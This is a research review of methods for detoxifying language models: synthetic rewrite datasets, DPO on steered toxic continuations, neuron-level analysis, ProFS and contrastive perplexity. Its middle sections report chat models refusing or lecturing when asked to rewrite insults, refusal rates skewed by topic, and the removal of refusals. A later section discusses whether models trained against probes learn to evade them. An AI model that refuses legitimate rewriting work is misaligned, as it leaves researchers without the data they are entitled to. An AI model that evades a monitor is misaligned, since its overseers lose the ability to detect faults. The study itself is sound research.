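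Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *LLM in the Loop* by keeping the toxic sentences the same. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, redo the ParaDetox rewriting task, then trained one copy of BART-large on the human rewrites and another on the machine-written ones. The machine-written data gave slightly higher STA (0.98 against 0.96) and much higher FL (0.91 against 0.71), but lower SIM (0.70 against 0.85). They conclude that the two datasets are of comparable quality, which seems generous for a task whose point is to keep the message. GPT-4o-mini also checked its own rewrites for lost meaning, and its judgments agreed only moderately with a test based on embedding similarity (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

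A few examples in the prompt reduce the overwriting considerably. In *LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation?*, Moskovskiy, Pletenev and Panchenko (2024) had Llama 3 rewrite the 19,744 toxic sentences in the ParaDetox training data, with no examples or with ten. They trained BART on each set of rewrites and scored the results automatically and with three human judges.

| Who wrote the clean half | STA | SIM | FL | J, automatic | J, human judges |
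|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.876 | 0.616 | 0.824 | 0.444 | 0.661 |
| Llama 3 8B, ten examples | 0.839 | 0.587 | 0.892 | 0.437 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3 70B, no examples | 0.978 | 0.507 | 0.899 | 0.445 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3 70B, ten examples | 0.896 | 0.596 | 0.863 | 0.462 | 0.733 |

(SIM is lower here than in the earlier tables because it comes from BLEURT, a different similarity model.)

The automatic scores are roughly equal, though Moskovskiy and colleagues also report a J of 0.479 for the human-data model elsewhere in the paper, higher than any in the table. Human judges saw a clearer difference. They preferred the larger Llama's data when that Llama was given examples, and the human data when it wasn't. With examples, the judges' SIM was 0.86, close to the 0.88 for human data, so the gain came from less toxic and more fluent output. Ten good pairs therefore replaced nearly 20,000 human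 rewrites, at least for this test set and a model of this size.

### Refusals leave gaps in the data

Chat models sometimes refuse to clean up an insult because the insult triggers their safety training. Estimates of the refusal rate vary widely. Moskovskiy and colleagues counted 94 refusals from Llama 3 8B over the whole training set when the prompt had no examples, and 22 when it had ten. Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B five examples, and it still refused to rewrite 213 of 671 test sentences.

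The model versions differ slightly, but the prompts may matter more. Yu and colleagues' prompt lists hatred, threats and pornography among the things to remove, while Moskovskiy and colleagues asked only for a non-toxic rewrite. Moskovskiy and colleagues also found refusals by searching for patterns from known examples, which could miss some.

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine models the same short rewriting instruction. They also counted an answer as a refusal if the model did the rewrite but added a moral lecture. On ParaDetox, refusal rates ranged from 3.7% to 20.1%. On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts with many references to social groups, the highest rate was 32.5%.

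Models refuse sentences on some topics more often than on others. Im and colleagues divided each topic's share of the refusals by its share of the original data, so a ratio above 1 means the topic is overrepresented among the refusals. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. The refused sentences were also generally more toxic than average. If researchers simply drop the refusals, a rewriter would be trained on too few of the harshest sentences and too few attacks on nationalities and religions.

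When Yuan and colleagues moved on from ParaDetox to 11,905 hateful posts, GPT-4o-mini at first refused to rewrite 4,103 of them. A second prompt recovered only 474, so 30% of the posts were left out of the finished dataset, ParaDeHate. Yuan and colleagues compare these refusals to the sentences that ParaDetox workers declined to rewrite, but a model may refuse a sentence that a person could easily rewrite. ParaDeHate has 8,276 pairs, exactly the number of posts that GPT-4o-mini agreed to rewrite, so the checks for meaning and toxicity seem to have rejected none of the rewrites.

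Moskovskiy and colleagues also tried versions of Llama 3 modified not to refuse. For the 70B model with ten examples, the human judges' J rose from 0.733 to 0.762, but the automatic J fell from 0.462 to 0.434. The unmodified model had refused only 18 sentences, too few to explain either change. The modification probably altered the rewrites in other ways, or the differences are noise.

### SynthDetoxM: nine models and a filter

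Outside English the shortage of human pairs is much worse. The 2024 TextDetox competition released only 400 per language. *SynthDetoxM* describes an attempt to fill the gap for German, French, Spanish and Russian. The team started from posts that human annotators had labeled toxic, used the Perspective API to find the toxic passages, and discarded sentences that contained none. They then built the pairs in four steps:

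1. They put ten human-written pairs in the prompt for each language, chosen for a large drop in toxicity and little change in meaning. No such pairs existed for French, so annotators wrote ten.
2. Nine open models, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, rewrote the toxic sentences.
3. A classifier trained to recognize refusals removed them. The team also dropped rewrites that had not reduced the toxicity score enough.
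4. They ranked the remaining rewrites by STA × SIM and kept the best.

The last step also catches refusals that slip through the filter, because their SIM is low.

The finished dataset has 4,000 pairs for each language. Llama 3.1 70B supplied the most accepted rewrites in German and French, Mistral Small in Spanish, and Qwen 2.5 in Russian, although Qwen occasionally included Chinese text in its answers.

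To test the data, the team trained the multilingual model mT0-XL on different sets of pairs and measured J on the competition's test set, which does not include French. The scores for 400 synthetic pairs are averages over ten separate subsets.

| Training pairs per language | German | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 human | 0.383 | 0.434 | 0.335 |
| 400 synthetic | 0.463 | 0.478 | 0.416 |
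| All synthetic | 0.484 | 0.521 | 0.471 |
| All synthetic, then 400 human | 0.483 | 0.540 | 0.413 |

The paper prints two sets of J scores comparing equal numbers of synthetic and human pairs. Synthetic pairs do better in both, but the human pairs score higher in the second set than in the first. In that second set, the synthetic advantage almost disappears in German (0.460 for 400 synthetic pairs against 0.446 for human ones) and Russian (0.475 against 0.472), though it remains larger in Spanish (0.402 against 0.344). The German result also depended heavily on the subset, with a standard deviation of 0.117. The full dataset leads clearly in both sets of scores, so the safer conclusion is that thousands of filtered synthetic pairs are better than 400 human ones.

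As with SmurfCat's ORPO pairs, two of the three factors in J were also used to select the training data. A separate comparison judged by GPT-4o makes it less likely that the gain is only an artifact of the metrics. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on all the synthetic data in 59% of cases and the model trained on human data in 19%, with the rest tied. The team suggests that human rewrites may be too nuanced for a small model to learn from, but they did not test this, and adding human pairs at the end did help in Russian.

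### Machine-written insults

The supply of toxic sentences limits all of these datasets. If a model could write the toxic half, any harmless sentence could become a training pair. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested this with five language models whose refusals had been removed. The models wrote toxic versions of the neutral half of ParaDetox and of negative movie reviews from SST-2, a sentiment dataset. The researchers then trained BART-large to turn each toxic version back into the original sentence.

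This gave ten synthetic training sets, which they compared with the human pairs from ParaDetox. All eleven rewriters were tested on the same human-written ParaDetox test set. The last two columns give the number of distinct insulting terms, first in the training data and then in the rewriter's output on the test set.

| Source and writer of the toxic half | STA | SIM | FL | J | Insults in training | Insults left in output |
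|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox, people | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 0.481 | 390 | 34 |
| ParaDetox, Llama 3 8B | 0.827 | 0.620 | 0.854 | 0.434 | 342 | 45 |
| ParaDetox, Llama 3 70B | 0.850 | 0.634 | 0.844 | 0.451 | 293 | 37 |
| ParaDetox, Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 0.645 | 0.847 | 0.428 | 320 | 45 |
| ParaDetox, Qwen3 32B | 0.863 | 0.623 | 0.854 | 0.455 | 367 | 36 |
| ParaDetox, Cogito v1 8B | 0.868 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.459 | 310 | 36 |
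| SST-2, Llama 3 8B | 0.864 | 0.481 | 0.764 | 0.322 | 353 | 42 |
| SST-2, Llama 3 70B | 0.826 | 0.559 | 0.794 | 0.362 | 326 | 47 |
| SST-2, Qwen3 8B | 0.812 | 0.544 | 0.800 | 0.349 | 363 | 49 |
| SST-2, Qwen3 32B | 0.868 | 0.490 | 0.787 | 0.338 | 386 | 40 |
| SST-2, Cogito v1 8B | 0.875 | 0.472 | 0.801 | 0.334 | 371 | 40 |

All ten synthetic training sets gave a lower J than the human one. The loss was 5% to 11% with ParaDetox sentences and 25% to 33% with SST-2. Pletenev and colleagues report only one score per training set, so the smallest gaps could be partly due to chance, but it's unlikely that all ten are.

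They also had GPT-4.1 compare outputs side by side (the paper calls this a human evaluation, but no people took part). Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 preferred the human-data model in 51% (near chance) to 62% of cases. The 62% came against the model trained on Llama 3 70B's SST-2 data, which has the highest J of the five SST-2 models, so GPT-4.1's comparisons and J differ on which synthetic data is worst.

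### Does a narrow vocabulary explain the gap?

Pletenev and colleagues blame what they call a lexical diversity gap. Language models repeat the same few insults, so a rewriter trained on their text doesn't learn to handle the variety of insults that people use. The premise is plausible, since *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that as the amount of text increases, vocabulary grows much faster in human writing than in synthetic writing, regardless of which model produced it. The human data in Pletenev's study also has the largest number of distinct insults, and the rewriter trained on it leaves the fewest insults in its output.

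Apart from that row, though, the counts give the explanation little support. Qwen3 32B's SST-2 set has 386 distinct insults, almost as many as the human data, and its rewriter left 40 in the output. Cogito's ParaDetox set has only 310, and its rewriter left 36. Across all eleven training sets, the correlation between the two counts is about −0.12, although Pletenev and colleagues describe it as clear. Without the human set it is about +0.12, which is close to zero and has the wrong sign. The SST-2 sets also average more distinct insults than the synthetic ParaDetox sets (360 against 326), yet they produce much worse rewriters.

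A count of distinct terms doesn't show how often each one appears, and Pletenev and colleagues argue that the frequencies are skewed as well. One swear word occurs 15,413 times in Qwen3 32B's text, while the most common term in the human data occurs 6,080 times. Skew looks like a better explanation, but it doesn't fit all the results either. Among the five most frequent terms in each dataset, the top one makes up 56% of uses for Qwen3 32B, 41% for Llama 3 8B and 42% for people. By this rough measure, Llama's insults are no more skewed than human ones, yet its ParaDetox rewriter did worse than Qwen's.

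The kind of word that is most frequent may matter more than its share. For both language models it is an intensifier, which a rewriter can usually delete without changing the rest of the sentence. The most frequent human term is a noun, and removing a noun often means finding a substitute. A rewriter trained mostly on deletions could struggle with sentences that need rewording. That would fit the synthetic ParaDetox results, where SIM and FL stay close to those of the model trained on human data and most of the loss is in STA, but nobody has tested this explanation.

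A shortage of insults would not explain the SST-2 results, where the loss is mainly in meaning. STA is about as high as with synthetic ParaDetox data, but SIM drops from around 0.63 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and FL drops too. Pletenev and colleagues suggest that adding toxicity to a sentence that is already negative often distorts its meaning. A rewriter trained on such pairs learns that its output need not mean quite the same thing as its input. The change of subject probably contributes too, since these models were trained to produce movie reviews and then tested on posts from Reddit and Twitter.

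The human data also has an advantage on this test that has little to do with diversity. Its toxic sentences come from the same sources as those in the test set and went through the same selection. Scores on a third collection of human insults would show how much of the gap is due to this similarity. Training on synthetic sets that differ only in their range of insults would test the vocabulary explanation directly.

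If limited vocabulary is part of the problem, it may be fixable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *PersonaHate* that asking for text in the voices of many different speakers widened the vocabulary of synthetic hate speech, although they used the text to train classifiers, not rewriters. For now, the evidence favors having people write the toxic half of a rewrite pair and giving the clean half to a capable model with a few good examples. For training a general model that continues prompts, machine-written toxic text may work better, particularly if it comes from the model being trained, because the toxicity to remove is the model's own.

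## DPO on steered toxic continuations, from GPT-2 to multilingual models

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2 to generate 24,576 pairs of continuations, steering one in each pair toward toxicity, and then trained the same model on them with DPO. They mainly wanted to know what DPO changes inside a model. They also released the pairs, and later studies have used them on a dozen other models, which helps to separate the effects of the data from those of the model.

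### Steering one of two continuations

Each pair contains two continuations of the same Wikipedia sentence from the Wikitext-2 collection. The chosen text is GPT-2's greedy continuation, generated by always taking the most probable next token. The rejected text is generated by steering GPT-2 with PPLM (plug and play language models). PPLM uses a classifier that estimates whether the text is toxic from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. During generation, PPLM shifts the activations in the direction that raises this estimate. GPT-2 still supplies the grammar and most of the vocabulary, so the result should read like its usual text, only more hostile.

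The classifier is a linear probe, a single vector that points in the "toxic" direction among the activations of the last layer. Lee and colleagues trained it on 561,808 labeled Jigsaw comments, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe that never flagged anything would score about 90% on the mostly non-toxic Jigsaw data that Li and colleagues used for a similar probe.

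This procedure needs no human writers or labelers. A continuation is labeled toxic because PPLM steered it, whether or not a reader would find it toxic. The chosen text is GPT-2's own unsteered output, so a GPT-2 trained to prefer it should stay close to its old behavior. Any other model trained on these pairs learns to prefer GPT-2's text, even though GPT-2 is usually much weaker than the model being trained.

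### Results on GPT-2

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) with $\beta$ set to 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They stopped when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, after about 6,000 pairs, or a quarter of the dataset. They tested the model on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that lead language models to produce extremely toxic text, and scored its continuations with the Perspective API.

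They measured quality by perplexity on Wikitext-2 and by an F1 score on the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences. Precision is the share of the model's tokens that also occur in the real continuation, recall is the share of the real continuation's tokens that the model produced, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
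| With the probe vector subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 | 0.193 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 | 0.195 |

DPO cut toxicity by more than half, while perplexity rose by 8% and F1 stayed the same. The reduction carried over to hostile test prompts, even though the training prompts were encyclopedic. In one example, the original model completes "You are such a piece of" with an obscenity. The trained model writes "work. I have been a fan of your work for a long", which is fluent and turns the insult into a compliment.

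The quality checks are fairly lenient, though. Both use Wikipedia text, the source of the training prompts, and neither measures how well the model writes after a toxic prompt. An F1 of 0.19 also means that most of the words already differ from the real continuation, so damage to the model could lower the score only slightly.

The method in the middle row of the table involves no training. Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the probe vector from the last layer's activations while GPT-2 was generating text, choosing the multiple to match the DPO model's perplexity. Subtracting this single direction achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

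### English pairs, 17 languages

Li and colleagues trained six larger models on the same English pairs and tested them in 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Russian. Their prompts came from RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 toxic prompts that professionals translated from RealToxicityPrompts or wrote to provoke culture-specific toxicity. The table shows averages over the 17 languages, before and after DPO.

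| Model | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.520 → 0.487 | 0.825 → 0.807 | 0.841 → 0.845 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.518 → 0.522 | 0.816 → 0.819 | 0.833 → 0.841 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.513 → 0.520 | 0.810 → 0.812 | 0.830 → 0.834 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.569 → 0.530 | 0.801 → 0.756 | 0.785 → 0.758 |
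| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.527 → 0.475 | 0.803 → 0.743 | 0.820 → 0.781 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.509 → 0.428 | 0.781 → 0.660 | 0.802 → 0.702 |

These reductions are large for training that included no text in 16 of the languages. They are also somewhat surprising, because earlier work found that English safety training against malicious instructions transfers poorly to other languages.

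The larger models remained more toxic, at least partly because they were trained differently. Li and colleagues updated every weight in mGPT and BLOOM 1.7B, but for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters they used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices that make up less than 2% of the total. When they trained BLOOM 1.7B both ways with the same settings, the QLoRA version stayed more toxic. The difference in the table therefore doesn't show that larger models are harder to detoxify.

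The effect also varied between languages. For mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech and most in languages closely related to English, such as Dutch and Spanish. Li and colleagues tried to predict this variation using sentence retrieval. For 200 prompts that exist in every language, they checked how often the model's internal representation of a prompt was closest to that of its English translation. Retrieval accuracy correlated with the percentage drop in expected maximum toxicity at 0.73 for mGPT and at between 0.59 and 0.78 for three other models. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech also had the least text in mGPT's original training data. Languages with even less text could fare worse, but the experiment couldn't include them because the Perspective API doesn't cover them.

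### The learning rate and the price in perplexity

Output perplexity rose in all six models, by between 13% and 37%. Li and colleagues trained mGPT at five learning rates between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$ and found that toxicity fell and perplexity rose steadily as the rate increased. Their main results for mGPT and BLOOM 1.7B, including the drop to 3.9%, come from the highest of these rates, which is ten times the rate Lee and colleagues used. A developer who cared more about fluency could pick a lower rate and accept more toxicity.

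Some of the increase in perplexity probably comes from the toxic prompts rather than from worse writing. About 40% of the RTP-LX prompts contain toxic words, and the most natural continuation of a toxic prompt is more toxic text. A model that avoids this continuation is less predictable, so the scoring model assigns its text a higher perplexity even if the text is well written. Li and colleagues explain the tradeoff this way. They also note that the perplexity distributions before and after training largely overlap, which they take as a sign that few outputs degenerated. Scoring the same models on harmless prompts would show how much of the increase remains without a toxic context.

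In one published example, the trained mGPT responds to a prompt that threatens violence by treating the threat as a quotation and continuing with a line about coming together, "according to the release". Given the Spanish translation of the prompt, it continues with a news report in which a president confirms the deaths of some young people. Both continuations are grammatical and neither is abusive, but the second is hardly an improvement in substance. Two examples prove little, but they are consistent with the model having learned Wikipedia's factual register along with the preference for non-toxic text.

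Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found a clearer loss of generation quality in newer models. They trained four models on the same pairs and scored toxicity with Detoxify, an open classifier. They report the logarithm of perplexity on Wikitext-2, which makes the changes look small, so the table converts their figures to ordinary perplexity.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikitext-2 | F1 |
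|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 21.8 → 23.3 | 0.193 → 0.195 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 7.0 → 14.7 | 0.225 → 0.221 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 100 → 172 | 0.231 → 0.228 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 5.8 → 7.5 | 0.221 → 0.223 |

Llama's perplexity more than doubled on Wikipedia text, so toxic prompts can't explain the increase. Gemma's starting perplexity is so high that the scoring setup was probably unsuited to it. The F1 scores barely changed. Llama's perplexity rose even though Yang and colleagues had added an extra penalty for drifting from the original model and tuned its strength to protect perplexity and F1.

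The chosen text may be part of the reason. GPT-2 had the same learning rate as Llama and a weaker extra penalty, yet its perplexity rose by only 7%. GPT-2 was trained to prefer its own most probable continuations, whereas Llama was trained to prefer text from a model with less than a twentieth of its parameters. This is only a guess, because Llama differs from GPT-2 in many other ways. Having Llama write its own chosen and rejected texts would test it directly.

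Lower toxicity doesn't seem to require this much damage. Yang and colleagues also tried small, fixed changes to Llama's activations without training. One setting gave the same toxicity as DPO (0.241) with a perplexity of 7.1, although F1 fell to 0.196.

### Why the larger models became less varied

Both Llama models and Aya-23 also lost diversity. Aya-23 lost the most, with Dist-2 falling from 0.781 to 0.660. Li and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that training on preferences makes a model's summaries more alike. Such training favors a particular style, and the model shifts probability toward it. The DPO loss has no term that rewards variety, so only the comparison with the reference model limits the shift.

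They describe the loss of diversity as especially large in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. That is true on average, but BLOOM 7.1B, which they also trained with QLoRA, became very slightly more diverse, so neither size nor QLoRA can fully explain the loss.

The pairs themselves may contribute. All the chosen texts are greedy continuations, which tend to be repetitive, while the rejected texts appear to be random samples, judging by the settings for PPLM. A model trained on these pairs could learn to favor predictable wording over varied wording, regardless of toxicity. This doesn't explain why BLOOM wasn't affected either, and testing it would require a second set of pairs in which both the chosen and rejected texts are sampled.

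Broader abilities showed little change in BLOOM 7.1B, the only model in which Li and colleagues tested them. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, each in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, none of the 12 scores moved by more than 0.7 percentage points, and ten rose. But BLOOM 7.1B also had the smallest rise in perplexity and no loss of diversity, so this is weak evidence about the models that changed more.

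### What changes inside the model

To see how DPO works on GPT-2, it helps to know how part of a transformer, the standard design for language models, operates. The model represents each token as a vector $\mathbf{x}$, and each layer adds something to it. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons, of which GPT-2 medium has 4,096 in each of 24 layers:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = g(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

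Each neuron has a key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, which is what it adds. The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to zero or just below. Its output, $m_i$, is the neuron's activation.

Lee and colleagues searched for value vectors that point in nearly the same direction as their toxicity probe. Several of these strongly raise the probability of insults or swear words. DPO barely changed them, and every weight vector in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But $\mathbf{x}$ had shifted enough by the time it reached the toxic neurons that it matched their key vectors less well, so the neurons became less active.

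The shift came from tiny changes to a great many neurons in earlier layers. Most of their value vectors moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but still contributed to it because most neurons are inactive at any given moment, and an inactive neuron's activation is slightly negative, which reverses the direction of what it adds. For example, if 1,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and the value vector of each moves by 0.001 away from the direction that reduces toxicity, the changes together push $\mathbf{x}$ by $1{,}000 \times (-0.1) \times (-0.001) = 0.1$ in the direction that reduces it.

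Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small because the loss keeps the model close to its reference model. Their low learning rate may also explain this, since 6,000 pairs in batches of four give only about 1,500 very small updates. However, Yang and colleagues found equally small changes to the value vectors at ten times that rate.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Suppressing a few toxic neurons seems to explain less than half of DPO's effect on toxicity, although the account so far suggests it is the main mechanism. Yang and colleagues set the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

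The rest of the effect is spread over the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. These opposing changes largely cancel, leaving an overall reduction.

Yang and colleagues divide the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether their value vectors point toward or away from toxicity and whether their original activations were positive or negative. Copying the activations of all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. This is good evidence that the effect is spread across many neurons, but weaker evidence that the four groups are distinct mechanisms, because together they contain, by definition, every neuron that moved away from toxicity.

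A few neurons can have a large influence on toxicity without accounting for much of DPO's effect. When Li and colleagues lowered the activations of just 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding, because Li and colleagues chose how far to lower the activations, whereas Yang and colleagues changed each neuron only as much as DPO does.

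This also affects the explanation for the transfer between languages. Li and colleagues found that the same 36 neurons respond to toxic prompts in many languages and promote related words in several of them at once. After English training, their activations fell in every language. This drop probably explains part of the transfer, but if toxic neurons account for as little of DPO's effect in mGPT as in the four models above, most of the transfer must come from the same diffuse changes as the rest of that effect.

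The trained model is still capable of writing toxic text, and Lee and colleagues restored GPT-2's original level of toxicity with a small modification.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these experiments assume that the rejected text is the toxic one. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of mislabeled pairs. They trained GPT-2 on 500 of the PPLM pairs, with the chosen and rejected texts swapped in up to half of them, and found that DPO was sensitive to the swaps.

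This follows from the loss. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, and swapping a pair reverses the direction in which it pushes the model. If a random fraction $p$ of the pairs is swapped, the average push shrinks to $1 - 2p$ of its full strength. That leaves 80% of the push when 10% of the labels are wrong, half when 25% are wrong, and none when 50% are wrong. The problem gets worse as training proceeds, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to their labels. Once the model has begun to prefer non-toxic text, those are mostly the mislabeled pairs.

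Uppaal and colleagues propose an alternative, ProFS, that uses the same pairs but edits the weights directly:

1. For each pair, subtract the model's internal representation of the non-toxic text from that of the toxic text.
2. Remove the component that reflects common words, which the model needs for ordinary grammar.
3. Find the few directions along which the differences are largest, using singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors.
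4. Remove those directions from the value vectors in the later layers.

Swapping the labels in a pair turns its difference $\mathbf{t}$ into $-\mathbf{t}$. This doesn't affect the third step, which depends only on the sum of the products $\mathbf{t}\mathbf{t}^\top$, because $(-\mathbf{t})(-\mathbf{t})^\top = \mathbf{t}\mathbf{t}^\top$. It slightly affects the second step, which uses the average of the non-toxic texts. ProFS worked almost as well with half the labels wrong as with none wrong. But because ProFS hardly uses the labels, it removes whatever the two halves of the pairs differ in most, even if that is topic or style instead of toxicity.

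Compared with the full method, skipping the second step cut GPT-2's toxicity much further, to 9.9%, but nearly tripled its perplexity and turned its output into fragments.

With 500 pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2's toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%, a relative reduction of 44%. DPO with 2,000 pairs lowered it to 36.4%, a relative reduction of 24%. ProFS also did better on three of the four larger models, though with slightly higher perplexity in two of those three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, since 2,000 pairs is a third of what Lee and colleagues needed for training to converge. Using the full dataset and the same classifier, Yang and colleagues achieved a relative reduction of 61% on GPT-2 with DPO. ProFS therefore seems the better choice when pairs are scarce or unreliable, and DPO when there are plenty of good ones.

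With the shorter DPO training, Mistral's perplexity barely rose, from 7.49 to 7.52, but its toxicity fell only from 42.5% to 36.4%. The learning rate produced the same tradeoff between toxicity and perplexity in mGPT.

Random swaps are also an idealized kind of error. A real classifier tends to make systematic mistakes, such as labeling text as toxic because it is written in a dialect or mentions a minority. These errors are all in the same direction, so more data would not average them out.

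### Letting the model's activations pick the pairs

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, October 2025) changed where the labels come from. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model without safety training, wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. The least toxic response became the chosen text and the most toxic became the rejected text. In one version of the experiment, an ordinary text classifier ranked the responses. In the others, one linear probe or the average of ten ranked them, using only the model's activations while it was writing.

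Toxicity is visible in the text, so detecting it doesn't require a probe. Wehner and Fritz used it as a test case for faults such as deception, which may not be visible. They were concerned that a model trained against a probe might learn to evade it and keep misbehaving.

| Who ranked the responses | Toxic responses | Perplexity on Wikitext-2 | Held-out probes (AUC) | New probes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
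| Text classifier | 11% | 37.2 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 37.0 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 36.9 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of responses were toxic. All three versions reduced this share substantially, with about the same perplexity. The text classifier's lead is weak evidence that it works better, because it amounts to only three or four of the 100 test responses and the same classifier did the final scoring.

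The last two columns show how well probes could still detect toxicity after training. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic response above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The held-out probes were made before the training but not used in it, and the new ones were trained afterward. Toxicity stayed easier to detect in the models trained against probes than in the one trained with the text classifier, contrary to the worry. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to keep the features that separate good from bad responses if the training rewards it for telling them apart. They ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy, so the ordering could change in a repeat.

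Many pairs of this kind also have only a weak contrast. If each response had an independent 23% chance of being toxic, all five would be clean for about 27% of the comments ($0.77^5 \approx 0.27$). The true share is probably higher, because some comments provoke toxicity far more than others. In those pairs the rejected text is also clean and scores only slightly worse on the classifier or probe, so the ranking may be close to arbitrary. PPLM avoids this problem by forcing a contrast, but the toxic text it produces is not what the model would have written by itself.

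## Contrastive perplexity: sets of paraphrases in place of single pairs

The PPLM pairs and Wehner and Fritz's pairs each contain one toxic text and one cleaner text, which could differ in topic and style as well as in tone. In *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, Klein and Nabi (2025) instead have a language model write several neutral and several toxic versions of the same sentence, then train another model on the whole set at once. Their method, contrastive perplexity (CP), compares the versions by perplexity and needs no reference model.

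### Several versions of one sentence

The source sentences come from SafeNLP, a dataset of 6,541 statements about 13 minority groups, all written by GPT-3. Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023) selected them from ToxiGen for *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*. Three people rated each statement from benign to very harmful, and Hosseini and colleagues kept only the statements for which all three agreed on the group being discussed. The harmful statements are mostly stereotypes and insinuations, and only 4% of the sentences are lewd.

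Klein and Nabi gave the benign statements to Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, in a version with few safety restrictions. They asked it for ordinary paraphrases of each statement and then for toxic ones. A made-up example on a milder subject shows what such a set looks like:

- Source: "The new clerk is still learning the job."
- Neutral versions: "The new clerk hasn't learned the whole job yet." "Our latest clerk is still in training."
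- Toxic versions: "The moron they just hired can't do the job." "That useless new clerk will never learn."

The toxic versions serve as hard negatives, which are rejected texts that closely resemble the chosen ones except in toxicity. Since every version is about the same clerk, a model has less opportunity to learn to prefer some topics, which is a risk with continuation pairs. The match is still imperfect, because "will never learn" is a harsher claim than "still learning", and a model could learn to avoid harsh claims as well as harsh words. The labels also come from the instructions given to Vicuna, so a mild version still counts as toxic if Vicuna was asked for a toxic one.

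Klein and Nabi present hard negatives as central to the method. They don't test a version with easier negatives, such as toxic sentences on unrelated subjects, so it's unclear how much the close resemblance contributes.

### The loss, step by step

Training first computes the perplexity $\phi(x)$ of each sentence $x$ under the model. Let $P$ be the set of neutral versions and $N$ the set of toxic ones. The mean perplexity of the neutral versions is called the prototype:

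$$c = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \phi(x)$$

Each sentence, neutral or toxic, then gets a similarity score that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the prototype:

$$s(x, c) = \frac{1}{\tau}\exp\left(-|\phi(x) - c|\right)$$

The constant $\tau$ is called the temperature. The last step divides the total similarity of the neutral versions by the total for all versions, with a weight $\alpha$ on the toxic ones:

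$$J = \frac{\sum_{x \in P} s(x,c)}{\sum_{x \in P} s(x,c) + \alpha \sum_{x \in N} s(x,c)}$$

The loss is $-\log J$. It is close to zero if all the toxic versions are far from the prototype.

Suppose that three neutral versions have perplexities of 8, 10 and 12, and two toxic versions have perplexities of 11 and 14. The prototype is 10. With $\tau = 1$, the similarities are:

| Version | Perplexity | Distance from prototype | Similarity |
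|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 | 2 | 0.135 |
| Neutral | 10 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Neutral | 12 | 2 | 0.135 |
| Toxic | 11 | 1 | 0.368 |
| Toxic | 14 | 4 | 0.018 |

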